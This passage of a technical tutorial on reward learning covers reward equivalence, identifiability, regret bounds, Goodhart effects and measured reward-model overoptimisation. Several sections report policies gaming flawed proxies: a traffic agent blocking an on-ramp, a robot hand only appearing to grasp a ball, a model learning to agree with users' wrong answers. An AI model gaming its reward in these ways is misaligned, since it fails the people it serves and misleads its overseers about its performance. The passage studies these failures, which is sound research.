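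Counting degrees of freedom shows how many independent changes to a reward function leave all values the same. In the two-state environment, a reward function has eight numbers, one for each combination of current state, action and next state. A policy is defined by two probabilities, one for going to state 1 from each state, and the visit counts of all policies lie on a flat two-dimensional surface that does not pass through the origin. Such a surface contains three linearly independent vectors, so keeping every value fixed imposes three independent conditions on the eight numbers and leaves five degrees of freedom.

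S′-redistribution accounts for four of the five degrees of freedom, because four of the eight transitions never happen and their rewards can be anything. Shaping accounts for one, because there are two potentials and their average over the starting states must be zero to keep the values unchanged. The two kinds of change do not overlap, so together they account for all five. The same counting argument works for any finite number of states and actions.

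### The same best policy with a different ordering

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank other policies differently. Let R₄ be the same as R₁ except that moving from state 1 to state 0 carries a penalty of 10. Staying in state 1 is still best under R₄. Starting from state 0, alternating between the states is better than never leaving state 0 under R₁, but worse under R₄, where its value is about −5.3.

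Skalse and Abate describe all the changes that keep the set of optimal policies the same. The best achievable return from each state s can become any number ψ(s), as long as the new rewards give every previously optimal action a return of exactly ψ(s) and every other action a lower return. How much lower does not matter, so these changes allow far more freedom than the three that preserve the whole ordering.

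Agreement on the best policy would be enough if training always found an optimal policy and the environment never changed. But reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and an agent trained on R₄ might end up staying in state 0 when alternating was the better second choice.

A change in the environment can expose the same disagreement. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and appears to have learned the right reward. If A is unreachable at deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

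This error exists before deployment, because the learned reward already ranks going to B and going to C differently than the user does. Comparing the orderings in the original environment would reveal the error, but training a policy and watching what it does would not. This is one reason Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions without training a policy.

### Agreement in one environment or in all of them

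Two reward functions that order policies the same way in one environment can order them differently in another, because S′-redistribution depends on the transition function and potential shaping depends on the discount factor.

An example adapted from Skalse's thesis shows what can happen when the transition function changes. A robot moves on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function pays 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. The other pays as follows:

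| Move | Up-left | Left | Down-left | Up-right | Right | Down-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |

Both reward functions give zero reward for moving straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under either function, since (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On a dry floor, where the robot moves exactly as intended, going right earns 1 under one function and −1 under the other, and the two functions rank the directions in opposite orders.

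A small change in the discount factor can do similar damage. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through a stopover. With γ = 0.9, shaping with a potential of 100 at the stopover adds 90 to the reward for arriving there and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 90 and the changes cancel. If the same rewards are used with γ = 0.95, the subtraction is discounted only to 95, and the stopover route loses 5. A larger potential would make the loss larger, so even a very small change in the discount factor can reverse an ordering. Skalse notes that researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a given policy.

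These are worst cases, and a learning method may not tend to find such contrived functions. Skalse suggests that a learner restricted to simple or sparse reward functions might avoid some of them, if the true reward is probably also simple or sparse.

Gleave and colleagues use a stricter notion of equivalence that does not depend on the transition function. It allows only positive scaling and potential shaping, which preserve the optimal policies under every transition function as long as γ stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that adding any reward that is not a difference in potential changes the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

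Two reward functions can rank policies the same way in every environment and still differ by more than shaping and positive scaling. Suppose one function pays only for pulling a lever in one state, giving 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. Another function swaps the two amounts. In any environment where a pull can lead to either state, both functions rank policies by how often, with discounting, they pull the lever. If a pull leads to neither state, both functions always give 0. The two functions therefore agree in every environment, but no combination of shaping and positive scaling turns one into the other. Skalse shows that two functions differ only by shaping and positive scaling exactly when they agree on all lotteries over runs from the same starting state, including lotteries that no policy could produce.

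### What the data leave open

If several reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of that data can determine which one is true. The reward function is then only *partially identifiable*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data, assuming the learner's model of how the data are generated is exactly right. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data would serve it equally well.

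The table applies their results to a fixed environment in which every state is reachable. A clip is a piece of a run, of any length.

| Data | What remains open | Best policies known? | Ordering known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the optimal policies | Yes | Usually not |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
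| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least scaling, and in some environments much more | Not always | Not always |

Perfect demonstrations contain little information about bad actions. A demonstrator who always stays in state 1 of the two-state environment could be following R₁ or R₄, because the data contain no instance of leaving. Real recordings can contain even less information, since an expert may never visit some states and may show only one of several equally good actions.

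A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after taking that action and β is a known constant. With β = 1, the demonstrator in state 1 would leave about 27 percent of the time under R₁ but only about once in 60,000 times under R₄. The frequency of each mistake shows how much return it loses. Under R₂ the demonstrator would also leave 27 percent of the time, so the data cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, but this is harmless because the two order policies identically. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes more generally that a learner using this model recovers the true policy ordering if the model is correct.

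Comparisons work the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can infer the difference in return between two clips from the proportion of people who prefer one to the other. If people never made mistakes, we could infer only which return was higher. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. Error-free comparisons would be the same if the middle outcome were worth 2. But an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 1.5, so the agent should take the gamble if the middle outcome is worth 1 and refuse it if the middle outcome is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy answers depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

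The result for clips also relies on comparing clips of different lengths, including comparing a single step with an empty clip. If both clips always have the same number of steps and stop before the run ends, adding a constant to every step's reward changes none of the predicted answers. But that constant can reverse the ordering when runs can end, as in the toy boat race.

Ambiguity that is harmless during training may become harmful when the environment changes. Demonstrations on the slippery floor cannot distinguish the two grid rewards, which conflict on the dry floor. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data that cannot distinguish rewards related by S′-redistribution. A reward function that fits such data perfectly can have any average reward in the new environment for any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. The result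 requires rewards that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, and demonstrations on both floors would distinguish the two grid rewards.

Assuming that the learner models people correctly is also unrealistic. Skalse's thesis finds that inferring a reward from demonstrations can fail badly if the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function. This holds for all three standard models of the demonstrator: optimal, Boltzmann-rational, and maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness. The thesis recommends carefully evaluating any reward function learned this way.

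## Why a small error in the reward can cause a large loss

A learned reward is safe to optimise if it is equivalent to the true reward, but one that is only close to it on average may still lead a policy to the worst possible behaviour. Training favours whatever behaviour gets the highest learned reward, so a large error on one rare action can do more damage than small errors everywhere else.

### An error on one answer in a thousand

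Suppose a language model can give 1,000 different answers to a prompt. The true reward is 0.5 for 998 of them, 1 for one excellent answer and 0 for one terrible answer. The learned reward is correct except that it is 1.5 for the terrible answer.

On answers drawn uniformly at random, the average error is 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015. The learned reward ranks 99.8 percent of all pairs in the same order as the true reward, and a developer who checks 100 random answers has about a 90 percent chance of finding no error. Yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the terrible answer, so its regret is 1, the difference in true reward between the best answer and the worst.

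A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. The table shows the best penalised policy when the reference policy gives all 1,000 answers equal probability. Without any training, the true value is 0.5.

| β | Probability of the terrible answer | True value | True value if the reward had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 0.441 | 0.506 |
| 0.1 | 95.1% | 0.028 | 0.565 |

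At β = 1 the policy hardly changes, so the error does little harm, but even a perfect reward would do little good. At β = 0.1 a perfect reward would really improve performance, while the flawed one makes performance collapse.

The collapse is abrupt because the weights are exponential. The learned reward gives the terrible answer 1 more than an ordinary answer, which makes it e^(1/β) times as likely as that answer. Once β falls below about 0.145, this factor exceeds 998 and the terrible answer is more likely than all the ordinary ones together. If the reference policy gave the terrible answer a million times less often, this would happen at about β = 0.048, so the developer could weaken the penalty only by a factor of three.

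The direction of the error also matters, because optimisation favours answers whose reward is overestimated. If the learned reward for the terrible answer had been −1.5 instead, the average error would be the same, but the policy would avoid that answer and lose nothing.

### What a low test error guarantees

A low test error limits regret, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a developer measures the average absolute error of the learned reward on test data from a distribution D over states and actions. Let C be the largest ratio between any policy's visit counts and the probabilities in D. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its visit counts, so its value under the learned reward differs from its true value by at most C times the average error.

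The policy that maximises the learned reward has regret of at most 2C times the average error. It scores at least as high on the learned reward as the truly best policy, and the learned reward can overstate its value by at most C times the average error and understate the best policy's value by at most the same amount.

In the example C is 1,000, so the bound is 2 × 1,000 × 0.0015 = 3, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005, and with a million possible answers it would have to be a thousand times smaller. If D never includes an action that some policy can take, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however small the test error. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that a test set can show that a learned reward is accurate only on the distribution of the test data, while optimisation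 necessarily changes the distribution.

This is a worst case. An error of 0.0015 on every answer would have the same average and do no harm, but a developer who knows only the average cannot tell which of the two has occurred.

With a KL penalty, the trained policy can't move as far from the reference, so a smaller C may apply. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound for this case. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, and call the policies that are optimal for them under the penalty π_r and π_r̂. The bound is

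regret ≤ C × Var_D(r̂ − r) / (2β).

Regret here means how much worse training on r̂ does than training on the true reward r, measured by the penalised objective with r in it. C is the largest factor by which any policy optimised for r̂, r or a blend of the two makes an answer more probable than it is under D. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that D includes every answer the reference policy can give.

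The penalised objective for the true reward equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π_r), so the regret of π_r̂ is β KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r). We can bound this divergence by gradually changing the learned reward into the true one. The divergence is at most half the largest variance of (r̂ − r)/β under the policies that are optimal for the rewards along the way. The variance under any of these policies is at most C times the variance under D, which gives the result.

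In the 1,000-answer example, the variance of the error on uniform data is about 0.00225 and does not depend on β. At β = 1, C is 2.7, the bound is 0.003 and the actual regret is 0.002. At β = 0.1, C is about 950, the bound is 10.7 and the actual regret is 1.1. The regret can exceed 1 because it includes the KL penalty. It is more than 500 times larger at β = 0.1, even though the test error is the same, because the policy concentrates on an answer that almost never appears in the test distribution.

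*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes earlier results for training on fixed preference data, where the guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the policy being trained.

### Finding the rare errors

A developer who corrects a learned reward by labelling typical answers from the current model with their true reward can miss some of its errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues show this in a simplified setting where the reference policy gives one of K bad answers with total probability ε, the learned reward overrates all of them, and each label corrects only the answer it belongs to. Finding all the bad answers by labelling the reference policy's own answers takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels.

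Their alternative, envelope sampling, draws answers in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible optimised policy would give them. It needs on the order of K log K labels, and they prove that no sampling method can improve on that order. However, the definition of "plausible" assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the learned one, which a developer usually can't verify.

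A controlled experiment is consistent with the calculation. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and an AI judge, prompted to reward agreement with the user, supplied the learned reward. Optimising for the judge's score raised the model's error rate from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent. After 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33 percent because 97 percent of those labels fell on correct answers. After 256 labels from envelope sampling, it was 2.1 percent. The researchers limited each question to two possible answers and deliberately built the flaw into the judge, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how common such errors are.

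Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study a robot planner that generates N candidate plans and favours those with high learned scores. They prove that if we know only σ, the standard deviation of the scoring error across these candidates, the true improvement can fall short of the apparent one by at most σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and that no smaller bound is valid. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound contains the same kind of term. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no way of choosing among the plans guarantees any improvement.

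This result gives an especially weak guarantee for a planner that always takes the top-scoring of N plans. The penalty for error is σ√(N − 1), while the top score's lead over the average grows as about √(2 ln N) standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. With 256 plans, the penalty is 16σ and the lead is about 3.3 standard deviations, so the guarantee fails once σ exceeds about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. With more plans, it fails at an even smaller σ.

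The loss is largest when the error inflates the score of the plan that the planner selects. Random errors would do much less damage, but a learned scorer's errors need not be random. The loss depends on the scorer's error on the plans the planner considers, which accuracy on held-out labels does not measure. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, harder search cut the true return by up to 76 percent while held-out accuracy stayed between 75 and 97 percent.

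### Goodhart's law and the turning point

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it usually refers to overoptimisation, in which the true return rises and later falls.

The 1,000 answers don't follow this pattern, because the true value falls from the beginning. Although the average error is tiny, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of about −0.32 on uniform data. Almost all the answers have the same reward, so the correlation depends on the two exceptions, and the learned reward ranks those in the wrong order.

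Replacing nine of the ordinary answers with excellent ones gives ten excellent answers, 989 ordinary ones and the same overrated terrible one. The correlation becomes about 0.64. As the penalty weakens, the true value rises from 0.5045 to a peak of about 0.512 at β = 0.32, then falls to 0.08 at β = 0.1. It rises at first because the ten excellent answers together gain more probability than the terrible one does. It falls later because the terrible answer's higher score eventually outweighs their greater number.

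Bakshi and Bose give an exact rule for the turning point. The derivative of the optimal penalised policy's average true reward with respect to 1/β is the covariance of the learned and true rewards under that policy. As 1/β increases, the average true reward therefore rises exactly as long as the two rewards are positively correlated on the answers the policy currently gives. A correlation measured before training determines only whether the average true reward rises or falls at first.

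*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under certain regularity conditions, the true value has at most one interior maximum or minimum as optimisation of the proxy increases. Under those conditions, a developer who saw the true value begin to fall could stop there without missing a later improvement. Without them, the true value can turn more than once. Suppose answers fall into four groups with successively higher learned scores, whose true rewards are low, high, low and high, and each group is rarer than the one before by a growing factor. As β falls, the policy concentrates on each group in turn, and the true value rises, falls and rises again.

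*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softened form of best-of-n sampling that picks high-scoring responses with high probability instead of always taking the top one. The paper's bound is best at an intermediate selection strength when the reward model has errors, and at ordinary best-of-n when it has none.

### The geometry of the turning point

The turning point also has a geometric explanation, which applies to tasks with many steps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that value is linear in the visit counts. In a finite environment, the visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is an arrow that points toward increasing value. Karwowski and colleagues treat training as steepest ascent, which always moves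 in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest.

In the simplest case, a model has three possible replies to one prompt: one accurate, one persuasive and one nonsense. The visit counts are the probabilities of the three replies, and all the possible combinations of these probabilities form a triangle.

| Reply | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 7 |
| Persuasive | 7 | 8 |
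| Nonsense | 0 | 0 |

If the model begins with equal probabilities, its true value is 5. Steepest ascent moves probability from nonsense to the other two replies, with slightly more going to the persuasive one. When the probability of nonsense reaches zero, the persuasive reply has a probability of about 53 percent and the accurate reply about 47 percent, and the true value has risen to 7.47. The path has now reached a side of the triangle, where the only way to increase the learned reward further is to replace accurate replies with persuasive ones. Replacing all of them lowers the true value to 7.

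If the angle between the two reward arrows is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of steepest ascent raises the true value. (The angle ignores any part of a reward function that doesn't affect how it orders policies, and it is zero exactly when the two orderings agree.) The path bends when it hits a side of the polytope, and the new direction may lower the true value. Later stretches are riskier because the gain in learned reward per unit of movement never increases along the path, and by then training has already made the changes that both reward functions strongly favour.

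Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule for a developer who knows only that the angle is at most θ. Suppose training is about to move from policy π_A to policy π_B. Some true reward within that angle would fall as a result if and only if

[Ĵ(π_B) − Ĵ(π_A)] / distance < sin θ × length,

where Ĵ is value under the learned reward, the distance is between the two policies' visit counts, and the length is that of the learned reward's arrow. The condition means that the move makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the learned reward. Tilting the true reward a further θ away then puts it more than 90 degrees from the move, so the move lowers the true value.

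The developer stops before the first move that meets the condition. For the three replies, the angle is about 13 degrees and the right-hand side of the condition is 1.40. The first stretch gains 6.16 per unit of distance, which is above 1.40, and the second gains 0.71, which is below it, so training stops at the peak between them. As long as the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true value of any point on the path.

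The rule can stop training earlier than necessary. If the learned reward for the three replies were exactly right but the developer still allowed for an angle of 13 degrees, training would stop in the same place and lose 0.47. In the researchers' experiments with grid worlds and other small environments, the rule prevented every drop in true return but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

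Without early stopping, a drop occurred in 19.3 percent of these experiments. We can infer little from this figure about reward models in use, because the researchers made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, random one. But it suggests that the geometry leads to a turning point fairly often, even when nobody designs the environment to produce one. Applying the rule to a real system would require estimating both the visit counts and the angle, which is itself a distance between reward functions.

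### Features the reward leaves out

A reward function may also cause harm by leaving something out, even if it is right about everything it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) illustrate this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent limited space and user attention, the example limits the sum of the squares of these four quantities to at most 100. The proxy reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

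Suppose the four quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Shifting resources towards the first two raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four equal 5. But the proxy, which counts only the first two, is then 10, and it can still rise to 14.1 if the other two, diversity and well-being, fall to zero. The true total is then also 14.1, lower than the 16 at the start.

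The general theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up some limited resource, and that the system pushes a fixed proxy as high as it can go. It also assumes that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Under these assumptions, the system ends up at or below any given level of utility, however low, if an attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

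The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all feasible states that reach a chosen level of utility. Slightly lowering an attribute that the proxy omits frees resources to increase one that it counts. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state that reaches the chosen level, so a system that fully optimises the proxy must end up below that level. The argument doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm, because it concerns only the end point.

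The cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen when the true reward was [1, 1, 1] and it picked rooms with certainty, because cleaning the attic and bedroom took nothing away from the kitchen. The theorem's assumption about resources didn't hold in that case. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that stops partway. The loss is limited if the unmentioned attributes can't fall very far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to have the system keep every attribute the proxy omits at its present level. Each gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, but someone must ensure that the system leaves alone a long list of things nobody has written down. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always counts the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement over short steps if the system never wastes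 resources. If it might waste them, it could sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a trivial gain, and the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Rewarding something extra can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which an agent maximises its average reward per step. The proxy gives a large reward M for reaching the final goal and a smaller one for a state that is useful only as a step towards it. Staying in that state earns M/20 per step on average. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in ordinary states. If that takes 1,000 steps, say, pursuing the goal earns only about M/1,000 per step, so the agent stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

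The error is small compared with M, but the agent can collect it at every step, as the CoastRunners boat did with its targets. The mistake is understandable, since a person might well approve of a step that leads to success. Potential shaping would avoid this mistake because waiting in the intermediate state would then earn nothing extra.

### Errors too extreme for a KL penalty

In the 1,000-answer example, a strong enough KL penalty limited the damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the penalty can fail to do so if the learned reward is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*.

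If the learned rewards of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Raising the probability of a rare set of answers from q to p adds roughly p log(p/q) to the KL divergence, so a policy can achieve this by making very rare answers with very high learned rewards only slightly less rare.

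For example, suppose the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The probability that an answer's learned reward exceeds one million is then 10⁻¹². Increasing that probability to 10⁻⁵ raises the average learned reward by about 20 but requires a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If the learned reward exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, the same increase in the average would require a KL divergence of at least 17.

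The true value hardly changes in the heavy-tailed case, because the policy behaves as before in all but one answer in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same true value. They use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for cases where the learned reward grows without limit but the true value is no better than before training. The chi-squared penalty, by contrast, is large here, because raising the answer's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

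The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the divergence will both grow, in which case the true value may grow too. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely if a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target. With its divergence limited, a policy can gain more learned reward from a few extreme errors in that reward than from better answers.

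Light-tailed errors are safer only if they are also independent of the true value. The best penalised policy weights each answer by exp(r̂/β), which is exp(true value/β) × exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true value, the second factor doesn't change the policy's average true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, weakening the penalty raises this average without limit if the true value has no upper limit.

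Independence is a strong assumption. The 1,000-answer example violates it, because the only error is on the answer with the lowest true value. It is also not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned reward is exact except for answers with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with standard deviation 2. The highest learned rewards then come almost entirely from large positive errors in that middle range. Selecting answers by ever higher learned reward can't raise the average true value above 1, even though much better answers exist.

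Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The rewards looked light-tailed on text from a language model, but on random text the evidence for the larger model was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile.

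The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and 2024 results for two small models are weak evidence about newer models. A bounded learned reward cannot have heavy tails, but imposing a bound can introduce a new error. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

Researchers have measured overoptimisation in language models, although stronger optimisation should keep helping if the errors in the reward are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because the features that earn an answer too high a reward may also make it worse.

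## What happens in experiments when a proxy is optimised harder

A flaw in a proxy does harm only if training leads the policy to exploit it. To test for this, researchers train a policy on the proxy and evaluate it with a true reward that they don't use in training. They either write the true reward by hand or use a larger reward model as a substitute.

### Hand-written proxies and larger networks

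Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies with neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward, although they generally scored higher on the proxy.

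In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. One of the four was a version of the traffic task that used average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Only larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of the drop.

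The count of five partly reflects the researchers' choices. In the glucose simulator, they used treatment cost as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the proxy, so an agent that spent more on insulin to keep the patient healthier counted as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues later made health the true reward. The five also exclude a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, although longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

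Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true return over 30 runs of a single policy. It was positive in most cases, even for policies that had already learned to exploit the proxy. But this correlation only compares runs of the same policy, so it does not show whether proxy and true return will still rise together as training changes the policy.

They also tried to detect hacking without the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a policy that people had checked. Each detector scored below 60 percent in at least one of five settings, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

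### Learned rewards and the gold model

For a learned reward, the true reward is usually human judgement, which is expensive to collect. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Stiennon and others, in which people rated text summaries worse after too much optimisation against a reward model. They also cite Atari experiments in which agents trained on a frozen reward model earned high predicted scores but low actual ones.

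*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense of human judges by replacing them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

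The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. For best-of-n sampling, the score is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it erodes.

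The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold score peaked at n = 10, the formula implies that picking the response with the highest proxy score from about 740 would be no better than picking one at random.

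Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and report that it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small amounts of training, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size.

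Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, they did not find that a larger policy exploited the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But they compared only two sizes, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

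The gold model labels every pair consistently, so it also leaves out the errors people can make when they prefer a response that only looks right. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their study.

Later work with the same design, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), found the same pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the rise and fall also appears in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. It adds that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

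### Retraining the reward model

To keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, developers often collect new preferences on the policy's current responses, train a new reward model and optimise again.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gold score after all the rounds is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

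The gain from retraining is βd log k. A second round adds about 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 million or 160 million. In each round, they used the gold model to compare pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps.

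After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. With repeated retraining, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains began to level off after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested.

The best version trained each reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from its original state every round. Averaging the scores of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because a policy that overoptimised early tended not to recover. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last in short steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues optimised heavily in every round. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the formula,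 but it does show that the order of retraining and optimisation matters.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the reward models themselves. They first standardised the scores, so that reward functions which order policies identically would count as equal, and then measured the difference between the distributions of proxy and gold scores. The difference shrank at first but grew again at high divergence, even in rounds where the two average scores were close. Reward models with similar averages can therefore disagree about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most to further optimisation. Comparing distributions can also miss disagreement, since two responses could exchange scores without changing either distribution.

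### Reward models that reason

Many newer reward models are language models that write out an argument before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) compares two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy model. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

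This is only one pair of judges, but it limits what we can conclude from Gao and colleagues' evidence about held-out loss. Their proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model, so proxies with equal loss may well have made similar errors. Two judges with different training can make the same number of errors on quite different inputs.

Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) attributes some failures in policy training to this problem. The researchers trained a judge to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy by 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another compared with training on verdicts alone. They also report that using this judge to train a policy improved performance on creative-writing tasks by 7 percent.

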